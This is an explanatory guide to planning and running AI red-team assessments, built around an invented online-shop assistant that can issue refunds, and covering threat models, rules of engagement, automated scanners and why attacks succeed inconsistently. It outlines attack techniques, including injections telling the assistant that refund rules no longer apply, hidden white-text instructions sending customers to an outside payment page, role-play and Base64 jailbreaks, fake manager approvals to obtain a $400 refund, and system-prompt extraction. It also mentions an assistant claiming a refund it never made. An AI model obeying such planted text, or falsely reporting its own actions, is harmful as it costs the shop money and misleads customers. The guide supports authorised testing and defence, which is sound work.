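# Red-teaming AI systems: planning assessments, building test environments and getting reproducible results

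## What is an AI red-team assessment, and what does it test?

An AI red-team assessment is an authorised attempt to make an AI system do what its owner does not want it to do. The testers act as an attacker, or sometimes as an ordinary user who triggers a failure by accident, and look for inputs that make the system reveal private data, produce harmful text or carry out an action it should have refused. They report what they find so that the owner can fix it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* more broadly in its glossary of security terms, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The definition adds that the testing often happens in a controlled setting and often involves the system's developers. Testers call what they test the target system, which includes the AI model and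 the instructions, filters, tools, data and application around it.

The term "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colours to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop simulation that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) attributes the term to the US military and the red to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in Cold War exercises. Computer security specialists adopted the practice in the 1980s, and AI developers borrowed it from them. In August 2023, thousands of people at the hacker conference DEF CON signed up to attack eight language models (CSET, *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*).

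### Penetration tests and benchmarks

Penetration testing is an older, related practice. One definition in NIST's entry for *penetration testing* describes evaluators who mimic real attacks to get around the security features of an application, system or network, often with the tools that real attackers use. In conventional software, they look for exploitable flaws in code or configuration, which normally persist from one day to the next. An example is an account page that displays any order whose number the visitor types in.

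Drawing on the work of Microsoft's AI red team, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) contrasts traditional security vulnerabilities with harmful model responses. Traditional vulnerabilities are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to grade for severity. When a model gives a harmful response, the tester is unsure how likely it is to recur, why it occurred and sometimes whether it counts as harm. An AI red team has to look for both kinds of failure. Because an AI system is still an information system, the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) treats AI red teaming as an extension of conventional security practice that adds attacks specific to language models.

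*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines benchmark evaluation as an assessment, typically automated, of model outputs against a fixed set of scored test items. Every model faces the same items, so models are easy to compare. A red team can choose its next input based on the last response, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this ability to adapt to the particular system as a key advantage over benchmarks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that benchmarks measure harms that somebody has already defined. Their team once connected a jailbroken model to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam from end to end, a risk they had no ready-made test for. Findings like that can later become benchmark items.

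A red-team assessment starts to resemble a benchmark when the team replays a fixed list of attacks and counts the successes. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that red teaming traditionally produced qualitative findings but is increasingly used to calculate success rates for comparing systems.

### A disputed term

Experts disagree about how broadly to define AI red teaming. In 2023 Microsoft told security professionals that it had become an umbrella term. Microsoft's testers looked for stereotyping and violent content as well as security holes, and they played both ordinary users and attackers. The same year, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raised concerns about equating red teaming with clever prompting, which some experts considered closer to stress testing. That narrow definition excludes model theft,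 training data poisoning and all AI systems that do not accept natural language.

Majumdar and colleagues also say red teaming has become too narrow, but they would widen it much further. They describe it as a critical-thinking exercise that should begin before anyone writes code, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all. Practitioners also differ in their focus. In interviews reported in *Organization Matters* (2025), staff of outsourcing firms described adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks, while other participants emphasized harmful content.

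Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six public exercises alongside the research literature and found no consensus on scope, structure or criteria for assessment. They warned that offering red teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater". One example they gave was the definition in the October 2023 US executive order on AI, which did not specify what flaws to look for, who should take part or how to report the results. The US government has since rescinded the order, as Gillespie and colleagues note, but NIST's glossary still uses the order's wording. The US defence lexicon on ai.mil describes AI red teaming as an "evolving term" for any of a number of testing exercises.

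Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed along thirteen dimensions. Some testers had thirty minutes and others had two weeks. One set of instructions was to "make the AI behave badly", while another named a risk area and listed its subcategories. The researchers then simulated 22,500 attacks, varying the instructions but keeping the attacking model and its method the same. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined harm. A customer therefore learns very little from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless the company also says which system the testers attacked, what behaviour they were trying to produce and what access they had.

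### How a shop assistant turns text into refunds

For example, a target system might be a customer-service assistant on an online shop's website. Logged-in customers can type questions, and the assistant can look up orders, read help documents and issue refunds. The shop allows refunds only on the customer's own orders, and a staff member must approve any refund over $100. The assistant is a model-backed target, meaning an application whose behaviour depends on a language model's output.

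A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on all the text so far. The software that runs the model picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The pick usually involves chance, which is one reason the same question can get different answers.

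The text so far is the model's context. In the usual design the model keeps nothing between replies, so the application assembles the context afresh each time. It includes the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions, which customers do not see), the conversation so far, any help documents it has fetched and the results of earlier look-ups. As the Japan AI Safety Institute explains, the system prompt and the user's prompt enter the model as one joined string. Developers can mark where each part begins and can train a model to give the system prompt priority, but that priority is a learned tendency and can fail. Current models enforce no robust boundary between the developer's instructions and untrusted content, and David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns developers against treating a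 model's response as if they did.

A model only produces text, so it cannot issue a refund by itself. To make refunds possible, the developers describe the available functions in the context and specify a format for requesting them. When the model produces a request, known as a tool call, such as `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=40)`, the application recognises the format, runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then writes a reply to the customer. Because ordinary code issues the refund, any firm check on the amount or on who owns the order belongs in that code.

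### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text in. For example, a customer might write that the refund rules above no longer apply and that order 4417 is due $400. Microsoft's training series *AI Red Teaming 101* includes a real case of direct injection, which it calls the "$1 SUV chatbot attack".

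In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants text in content that the application later adds to the model's context. Suppose the shop lets outside sellers upload their own return instructions. One seller adds a line in white type telling the assistant to send anyone who asks about a return to a payment page outside the shop. The seller never talks to the assistant, and the victim is a customer with an honest question about a return. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the same kind of attack on an assistant that summarises email. A scammer sends a message with a hidden instruction, and the assistant's summary then contains a malicious link. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC has warned that this class of vulnerability may never be fully mitigated and that defenders should focus on reducing its impact.

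A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse. The Japan AI Safety Institute sorts common techniques into two families. In the first, the attacker gives an instruction that competes with the safeguards, such as an order to play a role or begin the reply with a particular phrase. In the second, the attacker disguises the request in a form the safeguards do not catch, such as Morse code or Base64, which encodes data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The disguise works only if the model can decode it, so Bullwinkel and colleagues consider it a waste of resources to try advanced encodings on a small model that cannot.

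The terms "injection" and "jailbreak" overlap. A typed message that persuades the assistant to give a $400 refund is arguably both. The seller's white text is only an injection, because giving a customer a link isn't something the assistant should ordinarily refuse to do.

### The layers of the target system

A tester can attack the shop assistant at seven layers. The table gives one invented attack for each layer and shows whether testing the model alone, without the shop's software, would find the weakness.

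| Layer | In the shop assistant | An attack | Found by testing the model alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model, often run by another company | Role play gets the model to write a phishing email | Yes |
| System prompt | The shop's standing instructions | A customer gets the assistant to repeat them, learns of the $100 limit and asks for $99 | No, the shop's instructions are absent |
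| Input and output filters | Programs that block forbidden text on its way into or out of the model | A customer puts the forbidden words in a photograph, which a text filter does not scan | No |
| Retrieved documents | Help pages and sellers' return instructions | A seller hides an instruction in white type | In part: it can show that the model follows planted text, but not who is able to plant it |
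| Tools | Order look-up and refund functions | A customer obtains a tool call for a stranger's order, and the function pays without checking the owner | No |
| Application | The website, its servers and their software components | A customer uploads a crafted image that exploits an outdated component | No |
| User accounts | Logins and permissions | A customer changes a number in the web address and opens another person's conversation | No |

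A test of the model alone shows what the model will produce with no other safeguards in place. This is useful early on. Microsoft recommends it for learning how people could misuse a model and what its limits are, and developers can use the results to improve the next version. A test of the whole application shows what somebody can do to this shop and its customers.

The answers can differ in either direction. An output filter may stop the phishing email from the first row before it reaches anyone. The shop should not rely on that, because *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) cites work in which tricks such as invisible characters and look-alike letters got past widely deployed guardrails up to 100% of the time. A model that resists every jailbreak can also be connected to a refund function that pays anyone. The Japan AI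 Safety Institute makes this point about models that a company accesses over the internet from an outside provider, where even a well-tested model does not guarantee the security of the system that uses it.

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe two Microsoft operations that found weaknesses a test of the model alone would miss. In the first, the team examined an AI application that processed video and found an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component. A crafted file could make the server send requests to internal resources that an outsider cannot reach, a weakness known as server-side request forgery. The attack needed no prompt, and the developers responded by updating the component and isolating it from the network. In the second, the testers discovered the names of internal functions by using prompt injections in a language with little training text. They then used an indirect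 injection to generate a script that called those functions, and when they ran the script, it extracted private user data. A conventional penetration test would probably have missed the exposed function names, and a test of the model alone would have missed the script's access to private data.

### Attempts and judges

An attack is a specific input, or sequence of inputs, meant to produce unwanted behaviour. An attempt is one execution of an attack against the target system. After each attempt, a judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, decides whether it succeeded. Chouldechova and colleagues write the judge as a function that takes the response and the original request and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. They distinguish the judge from the criterion the testers care about, such as whether a response breaks company policy, because the judge only approximates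 that criterion, often poorly.

The refund attack shows how a judge can go wrong. Suppose the assistant replies that it has sent $400 to the customer's card, but it made no tool call and no money moved. A judge that checks only the reply returns 1, while a judge that checks the payment records returns 0. The assistant can also refuse politely after the refund has already gone through, in which case the scores are reversed. Which judge is right depends on the behaviour the shop wants to prevent. If the shop cares only about losing money, checking the payment records is enough. But a false statement to a customer can also be costly. Gillespie and colleagues mention that Air Canada was liable in 2024 for an incorrect claim by its customer-support chatbot.

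## How is an assessment planned and carried out?

An assessment begins with a written proposal and ends when the team has retested the repaired system. The Japan AI Safety Institute's guide divides the work into fifteen steps: five for planning and preparation, five for designing and running the attacks, and five for reporting and repair. The institute published the guide in September 2024 and revised it in March 2025, after red-teaming a system that answers questions from retrieved documents. The guide's web page, *AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド* (2024), still listed that revision, version 1.10, as the latest edition in August 2026.

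Other organisations divide the work differently. *Red Teaming for Gen AI Harms*, from the UK communications regulator Ofcom, describes four typical phases but no single formula. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, divides the work by what the team tests. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) covers the model, the implementation around it, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while it runs. OWASP's project page, *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*, also offers a newer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* with eight phases. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the first phase covers objectives, the mix of skills in the team and the rules.

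The guides also differ on when to assess risk. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI security testing* puts threat identification near the start but risk assessment after the tests. The Japanese institute has the team rate each risk before testing, to choose what to attack, and again in the final report. Early rating saves effort, but a risk that everyone underestimates at the start may never be tested. For agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools (such as an assistant that can pay refunds), OWASP AI Exchange refers testers to a separate red-teaming guide that it produced with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

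### Purpose and system description

The manager responsible for the system, or the security department, drafts the proposal, and the organisation's management decides whether to go ahead. The stated purpose should be narrow enough to make clear what counts as a finding. For the shop, the purpose might be to learn, before offering the assistant to every customer, whether anyone can use it to obtain money or customer data they have no right to. "Check that the assistant is safe" would be a poor purpose, because a team with limited time cannot show that. The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that real attackers may succeed even if every attack in the exercise fails.

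The team then collects system and network diagrams, and traces where the model's inputs come from and where its outputs go. The institute suggests asking what other software does with the model's output, what sources the model can read and whether it learns from its users. In the shop's case, the output can trigger a refund, the sources include documents that outside sellers wrote, and the model does not learn from customers. From these answers, the team can identify the refund function and the sellers' documents as places to attack.

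For each component, the team also notes whether the shop bought it, took it from an open-source project or wrote it. The component's origin largely determines how much the testers can see. With a commercial model they can usually do only black-box testing, without knowledge of the internals. With the shop's own refund function they can do white-box testing, which means reading the code. The institute considers black-box testing closest to an outside attacker's position, but testers can waste days finding facts that a developer could supply in a minute. The shop can combine the two by having one tester work with only a customer's login while another reads the code.

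### The threat model

A threat model describes who might attack the system, what access they have and what they stand to gain. For the shop assistant, the most likely attacker is a customer with an ordinary login who wants money. Another possible attacker is a seller who can upload return instructions and wants to divert other people's payments. An employee or contractor might already know the system prompt. The Japanese institute asks teams to consider both insiders and outsiders, and entry through offices and data centres as well as over the internet.

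Users can cause failures without attacking the system. The institute recommends inventing profiles of typical users, partly because people can receive harmful information by accident. Resilient Cyber's *Implementing GenAI Red Teaming* reports that OWASP likewise wants testers to consider the person the system affects as well as the adversary.

The team uses the threat model to develop risk scenarios, each of which identifies a weak point and the damage an attack there could do. In the detailed annex to the Japan AI Safety Institute's guide, the attack planner proposes weak points and techniques. Data scientists and IT security staff judge whether each attack is feasible and how it would affect the system, while the system's managers and domain experts judge the damage to the business. In the institute's example, the team then scores feasibility and impact from 1 to 3 each and adds the scores.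 A total of 5 or 6 means high risk, 3 or 4 medium and 2 low.

A customer needs no special tools to ask the assistant for a large refund, so the shop might score feasibility at 3. It might score impact at 2 if the losses are likely to stay small. The total of 5 counts as high risk. The institute presents this arithmetic only as an example, and its weakness is that an easy attack that does almost no harm gets a 4, the same as a very difficult one that shuts down the whole shop. A team that worries more about rare disasters should give impact extra weight.

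The ratings also depend on the test environment. The institute worked through seven scenarios for a chatbot that answered questions from a company's internal documents. It set aside the scenario in which users read documents above their access level, rating the attack's feasibility as low because the environment did not manage access rights. A company that does manage them would have to rate the scenario again.

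### Three attack goals for the shop assistant

The shop's team chooses three goals and agrees on a success criterion for each before anyone writes an attack.

| Attack goal | Attacker | Success criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain more than $100 without staff approval | A customer with an ordinary login | During one attempt, refunds on a single test order total more than $100, and no staff approval precedes the payment that crosses the limit | Refund database |
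| Read a stranger's order | A customer with an ordinary login | A reply to test customer A contains the invented delivery address that exists only in test customer B's order | Log of replies |
| Send a customer to an outside payment page | A seller who can upload return instructions | A reply to an ordinary question about a return contains the testers' web address, which the customer never typed | Log of the whole conversation |

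The wording of each criterion prevents a dispute after the test. The first counts the total refunded on an order because the assistant might pay $60 twice, and a developer could then argue that neither refund broke the rule. It ignores anything the assistant only claims to have paid. The second uses an invented address because a language model can make up a plausible address that looks like a leak but isn't. If the look-up function returns B's order but the assistant leaves the address out of its reply, the attempt fails by this criterion. The testers should still report the look-up, since the function gave the model data that customer A had no right to see.

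The Japan AI Safety Institute also has the team decide how far to take each attack. Testers can stop once they have shown that an attack is possible, gather evidence that it would probably work, or carry it out in full. All three of the shop's criteria require them to carry it out in full, so the tests need orders and accounts that don't belong to real customers.

### Scope and rules of engagement

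The scope lists which parts of the target the testers may attack, from where and in which environment. The shop's scope covers the assistant, the refund and look-up functions and the store of sellers' documents, but not the card company's systems. The rules of engagement, a term from penetration testing, set the permitted hours and techniques and list the people to contact. An AI target needs some extra rules.

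The shop can authorise attacks on its own website, but it needs the provider's consent to attack another company's model. The institute tells teams to comply with the terms of use of any outside service, and the shop should ask for written permission if the terms are unclear. In their study of instruction wording, Feffer and colleagues had authorised access to one family of closed commercial models. They asked several other companies for permission to test theirs, received no reply and did not test those models.

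The rules should also cap queries and spending. The institute warns testers not to flood a service whose commercial licence limits queries. It also warns against single queries that need enormous amounts of computing, since they can slow the service for everyone else. The shop might set a daily message limit and a total spending limit, and name one person who can raise either.

A provider that detects a stream of jailbreaks may suspend the account that sent them. If the live assistant uses the same account, real customers lose service too, so the testers need their own accounts and access keys. The shop's fraud department may also block the test customers. To avoid such interference, the institute suggests asking security staff to suspend some monitoring or suppress alerts. But it also wants the report to state whether the system's operators noticed the successful attacks, and operators can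 hardly notice them with the alerts off. The shop could leave full monitoring on for a few agreed attacks. In either case, the security manager should have a list of the test accounts, to distinguish the tests from any real attack that arrives during the exercise.

The team needs rules for handling harmful output because people have to read it. Feffer and colleagues found narratives of murder, abuse and self-harm when reviewing their results. They decided to share the full collection of attacks and responses on request with researchers and the safety teams of affected developers, instead of publishing it. A shop's testers will probably see milder material, but the rules should still cover who may read it, where the team stores it and whether a tester can decline a topic.

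Finally, the team needs stop conditions for attacks that trigger real actions. The Japanese institute has everyone agree before the test on when to stop, how to repair any damage and whom to tell. The shop's testers should stop at once if a refund reaches the live payment system, a tool call touches a real customer's order, or a planted instruction turns up in a real customer's conversation. The last could happen if the live assistant reads from the same document store. The rules should name someone who can switch off the refund function at any hour of the test. A separate test environment makes such accidents less likely, but a single wrong setting can connect it to the live system.

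### Team, schedule and query budget

The institute's red team has two core roles: an attack planner, and experts on the system and its field of use. The planner designs and usually conducts the attacks, and must be independent of the manager whose system is under test. The experts advise on what would cause real damage. For the shop, a clerk from the refunds desk could be as useful as a data scientist, because the clerk knows which requests staff approve without checking closely. An organisation without enough skilled people can hire an outside firm. The institute recommends a contract that covers confidential information and security measures, bans subcontracting, and possibly covers liability for anything that goes wrong during the exercise.

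The institute wants the first full assessment done before release, with enough time left to fix what the team finds. It recommends further rounds after release, for instance when the developers change the system prompt, the model or the defences. A large system may need separate tests of its parts first.

A query budget shows whether the plan fits the schedule. Suppose the shop's team writes 20 attacks for each of its three goals and tries each attack 10 times, for a total of 600 attempts. (Ten is a placeholder, since the right number depends on how rare a success the shop cares about.) If each attempt takes four customer messages, and each message takes two calls to the model, one to request a tool and one to write the reply, the team needs 4,800 calls. At 20 calls a minute, these take four hours, not counting retries. If a person then spends two minutes reading each conversation, the reading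 takes 20 hours. A judge program that queries the refund database can replace much of that reading for the first goal.

### Reconnaissance and attack design

During reconnaissance, the testers find out how the target behaves before they try to break it. Testers with access to the documentation can look up the filters, the system prompt, each tool's permissions and the results of earlier tests. Those with only a customer's login have to ask the assistant what it can do and request a small legitimate refund to see which details it requires. They may also try to extract the system prompt. The Japanese institute lists this as an attack in itself because the prompt helps an attacker write better injections.

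The institute breaks an attack scenario into three stages. First, the malicious text must get past any input checks, or into a source that the model reads. Then the model must produce the harmful output. Finally, that output must get past any later checks and cause damage. For the shop's first goal, the customer's message has to pass the input filter, the model has to request a $400 refund, and the refund function has to pay it without an approval. If the function blocks the refund, the shop loses nothing, but its developers learn that only the refund function is protecting the money.

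Testers can design such an attack by working backwards from the damage, as the institute recommends. They start with the output they want, the tool call `issue_refund(order=4417, amount=400)`, and ask what the model would have to read before producing it. This could be a message claiming that a manager approved the refund by telephone, or a fake approval notice formatted like the result of an earlier look-up.

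Sometimes a team drops a scenario because running it would be illegal or unethical. The institute wants the report to list high-risk scenarios of this kind, so that the owner knows nobody tested them.

### How the wording of instructions changes the findings

Before the attacks begin, the testers, or the program used in their place, need instructions on what to look for. Feffer and colleagues measured how much these instructions matter. They took five sets from real exercises run by Anthropic, Meta, the South Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) at three levels of detail, producing 45 sets in total. For physical harm, the vaguest version named only that category, the next named loss of life, and the most detailed asked for step-by-step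 instructions for making the poison ricin.

An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each set. The researchers then used a published method called PAIR, in which the attacker repeatedly revises a prompt based on the target's responses. They ran 22,500 attacks against five models with public weights, and 20,812 produced usable results. Another model scored each response on a ten-point scale, with 6 or more counting as a success. The table gives the share of attacks that met this threshold.

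| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Level of detail about the harm: low / medium / high | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Length: short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Worked examples: without / with | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Explicit definition of harm: without / with | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The effect of more detailed instructions differed by type of harm, which the averages don't show. Success rates for physical harm and loss of autonomy fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, the rate fell from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. For physical harm, attacks on GLM-5.2, a heavily guarded target, succeeded 13.9% of the time under the vague instructions but only about 5% of the time under either of the more specific versions. The researchers suggest that naming a severe harm triggers the model's refusals, while a vaguer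 request can get past them.

Instructions affected outcomes, but they didn't explain most of the variation. The four properties in the table accounted for about 6% of it, and adding the target, the kind of harm and the template raised this to about 10%. In the researchers' statistical model, switching to a different kind of harm changed the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24 on average, compared with 1.31 for switching to a different target. The same patterns appeared when the researchers used a commercial frontier model as the attacker and when they used it as a target.

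The evidence is strongest for the kind of harm and the level of detail, because the researchers varied these deliberately. They recorded length, examples and definitions afterwards. Examples and definitions did not vary within a template, so their apparent effects are based on just five texts and could be due to other features of those texts. The result for length depends on the analysis. Long instructions had the highest raw success rate, but short ones did better once the statistical model adjusted for other factors. One AI judge scored everything. No human testers took part, and people may react differently to the same wording.

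None of the attacks involved refunds either, so the shop cannot assume that adding examples will help its testers. It can easily try two versions of the instructions, one that states only the goal of getting money out of the assistant and one that also includes a worked attack. The version with the higher success rate is not necessarily better, because testers who copy the example may succeed often but find only one weakness. Feffer and colleagues recommend disclosing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the exact text would help attackers.

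### What people and automated tools do well

The Japan AI Safety Institute distinguishes between manual testing, automated tools that run prepared attacks, and AI agents that write attacks from a stated objective. Its list of tools includes NVIDIA's garak and Microsoft's PyRIT. Garak is a scanner that sends a model large numbers of known attacks and checks the responses for signs that an attack worked. PyRIT is a toolkit for building attacks, and it can use one model to converse with the target, adjusting each message to the last reply.

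Prepared attacks are quick to run and easy to repeat exactly. They suit the start of the attack phase, when the team wants to know which of hundreds of published tricks work on the model. In the institute's process, the team runs them after writing attack scenarios for the application and before tailoring individual attacks to those scenarios. If queries are limited, the team can follow Microsoft's advice and leave out encodings that a small model cannot decode, although a short trial may be the only way to find out what an unfamiliar model can decode.

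Scanners also raise many false alarms. The institute advises treating their hits as candidates and having an expert check each one by hand. For instance, a scanner that reads only the assistant's replies would count a refund as paid when the assistant had only claimed to pay it. A list of general attacks also won't include an attack that depends on how this shop works. To find one, someone has to notice that outside sellers can upload documents and that the assistant reads them to customers who trust it.

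A manual tester can react to surprises. If the assistant declines a $400 refund but mentions that it needs an approval code, the tester may drop the planned attack and ask what the codes look like. But the institute points out that the results depend heavily on the tester's knowledge and skill. Testers also get tired, and few will type the same message fifty times without changing a word.

AI agents fall in between. They can invent attacks an expert would not have considered, but the institute warns that they need careful tuning and someone who knows how to direct them. The Japan AI Safety Institute's March 2025 annex recommended manual work for attacks that take several messages, because the automated tools did not yet support them. That advice is now dated because PyRIT and similar programs can run such conversations.

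The shop's team could run garak against the model on the first night and check the hits by hand the next morning. One tester would then build the refund and seller attacks around the techniques confirmed to work. Once an attack works, the harness repeats it with identical wording. The institute recommends retrying failed attacks, because an attack may succeed only after several tries.

### Triage and reporting

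After the attacks, the testers ask the shop to delete the temporary accounts and restore any defences it relaxed. They count an apparent success only if the database or the logs show that it met its criterion, and they work out what conditions each success needs. They also group successes that share a cause. If role play, a false claim of approval and a fake look-up result all produce a $400 refund because the refund function does not check for approval, the shop has one serious fault. Counting three would exaggerate the problem and might lead the developers to block three phrasings without fixing the function.

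When a finding is critical and urgent, the institute wants the team to tell the people responsible immediately, through the route they agreed on before the test, rather than wait for the report. The shop might then switch off refunds that afternoon.

For everything else, the institute recommends two reports. The red team writes the first, describing what it did and what happened. The system's managers and other departments check it for factual errors. The managers then write a final report on the likely business damage and the options for repair. Separating the reports keeps an argument about cost from changing the account of the facts. But it also lets managers judge how serious the faults in their own system are, which is a reason for senior executives to read both.

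The managers rank the repairs by urgency and risk, and the institute suggests separating emergency, provisional and fundamental measures. The shop could turn off refunds through the assistant as an emergency measure, then restore them with a $100 limit in the function's code. It could later build an approval step that the model cannot imitate. The testers then repeat the original attacks against the repaired system and add new variants, because a filter that recognises only the old wording would pass a test that repeated only the old attacks.

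## Why does the same attack work once and fail the next time?

A tester sends the shop assistant a fake approval from a manager and receives a $400 refund. Five minutes later, the assistant politely refuses the same message. Conventional software flaws tend to behave the same way every time, so someone used to testing websites may suspect that a developer has fixed the fault. In an SQL injection, for example, the attacker types a piece of a database command into a form, and the website runs it as part of its own command. Typing `' OR '1'='1` into a vulnerable search box can return every record instead of one. The database follows fixed rules, so the same input sent twice to an unchanged server usually gives the same result.

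A tester can send a language model the same prompt 15 times and get 15 different responses, according to *This One Weird Trick* (2025), an article from the security consultancy SpecterOps. If the tester is trying to get a refund from a shop's chatbot, the variation doesn't matter when all 15 responses are refusals in different words, but it does when one of them grants the refund.

Attacks on websites can also work once and fail the next time. Some flaws are race conditions, which appear only when two operations overlap. Two requests might spend the same gift card before either has updated its balance, and an attacker may need hundreds of tries to get the timing right. A cache can return a saved copy of a page without running the tester's input. A load balancer spreads visitors across several servers, and if one of them has missed a security update, the attack works only on visits that reach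 that server. This variation is a side effect that engineers can usually trace, whereas developers introduce some of the variation in a language model on purpose.

### Sampling and temperature

Picking each token by chance is known as sampling. The probabilities behind the pick start out as scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and the usual formula for converting them is:

`p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)`

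Here z_i is the score of token i, p_i is its probability, and exp is the exponential function. The sum covers the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the software favours high-scoring tokens.

Suppose the assistant has only two possible next tokens. One begins a refusal and has a score of 2, while the other begins a compliant reply and has a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the probability of compliance is 2.72 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.27. The table gives the probability at other temperatures.

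| Temperature | exp(2/T), refuse | exp(1/T), comply | Probability of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.72 | 1.65 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 2.72 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 54.6 | 7.39 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | about 485 million | 22,026 | 0.00005 |

The probability of compliance approaches 0 as the temperature approaches 0. At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software skips it and always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. A tester who sets the temperature to 0 would therefore see this attack fail every time, while customers of a live assistant running at a temperature of 1 would get past the refusal in about one attempt out of four.

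A low temperature makes replies more consistent, but it doesn't make them safer. If a slightly better attack swapped the two scores, the model would comply with probability 0.73 at a temperature of 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and every time under greedy decoding. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, ran four published jailbreak methods against five models. Raising the target's temperature from 0 to 1 changed success rates by up to 18 percentage points, increasing them for some attacks and reducing them for others.

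Other settings also affect whether an attack works. With top-p sampling, the software keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a chosen total. In the example, a top-p of 0.7 at a temperature of 1 would leave only the refusal, which has a probability of 0.73, so the attack would never work. Some services also let users fix the seed, the starting value for the random number generator. If the seed and the probabilities stay the same, the software picks the same tokens again.

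### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

Identical inputs often produce different replies even under greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. *CoRun* (2026) notes that a model can produce different text for the same prompt even when the user fixes both the sampling settings and the seed. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that, across thousands of fixed-seed queries to OpenAI's service, the replies occasionally diverged, mostly at a small number of token positions.

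The cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers that aren't whole in a format called floating point, which keeps a limited number of digits. A computer that kept only three digits would round 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice would still give 1,000. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 would round to 1,010. Real hardware keeps more digits, but a model adds up long lists of numbers for every token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. Its program added the same eight numbers, whose true sum is zero, in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals.

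Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation for why the order of calculations changes from one attempt to the next. The explanation is that a GPU, the type of chip that runs most language models, has many cores working in parallel, and the order in which they finish varies. The lab argues that running a model rarely involves operations that depend on which core finishes first. When it repeated one matrix multiplication a thousand times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit.

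A server may process the same attack in a different batch each time. To use the hardware efficiently, it processes several users' requests together, though no text passes between them. In a large batch, each core can add up all the numbers for one request. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits a single request's sum among several cores and then combines their partial totals. This changes the order of the additions, which can change how the result is rounded. The same batch would give the same result again, but a customer can't control how many other people are using the service. If the shop's testers run an attack at three in the morning and repeat it at noon, the difference in the provider's other traffic may be enough to change the reply.

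Load can change a model's answers as well as their wording. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested SGLang, an open-source program for running language models, and found that changing only the load altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* also reports significant differences in responses after changing the number or version of GPUs, especially for models that reason at length before answering.

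Rounding errors are tiny, so they matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If an attack has brought their scores to 2.001 and 2.000, a small error can change which one the model picks. That token influences every token after it, so the change can turn a refusal into compliance. Testers are likely to encounter near-ties because someone who revises an attack until it works will often stop at a version that barely works.

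Thinking Machines Lab gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different replies. The most common reply appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged at Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

### Deterministic inference and its cost

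Thinking Machines Lab then rewrote the operations that add up numbers so that each request's additions follow the same order regardless of batch size. With these batch-invariant operations, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The lab measured the slowdown on a smaller model running on vLLM, another open-source serving program. Generating 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved version.

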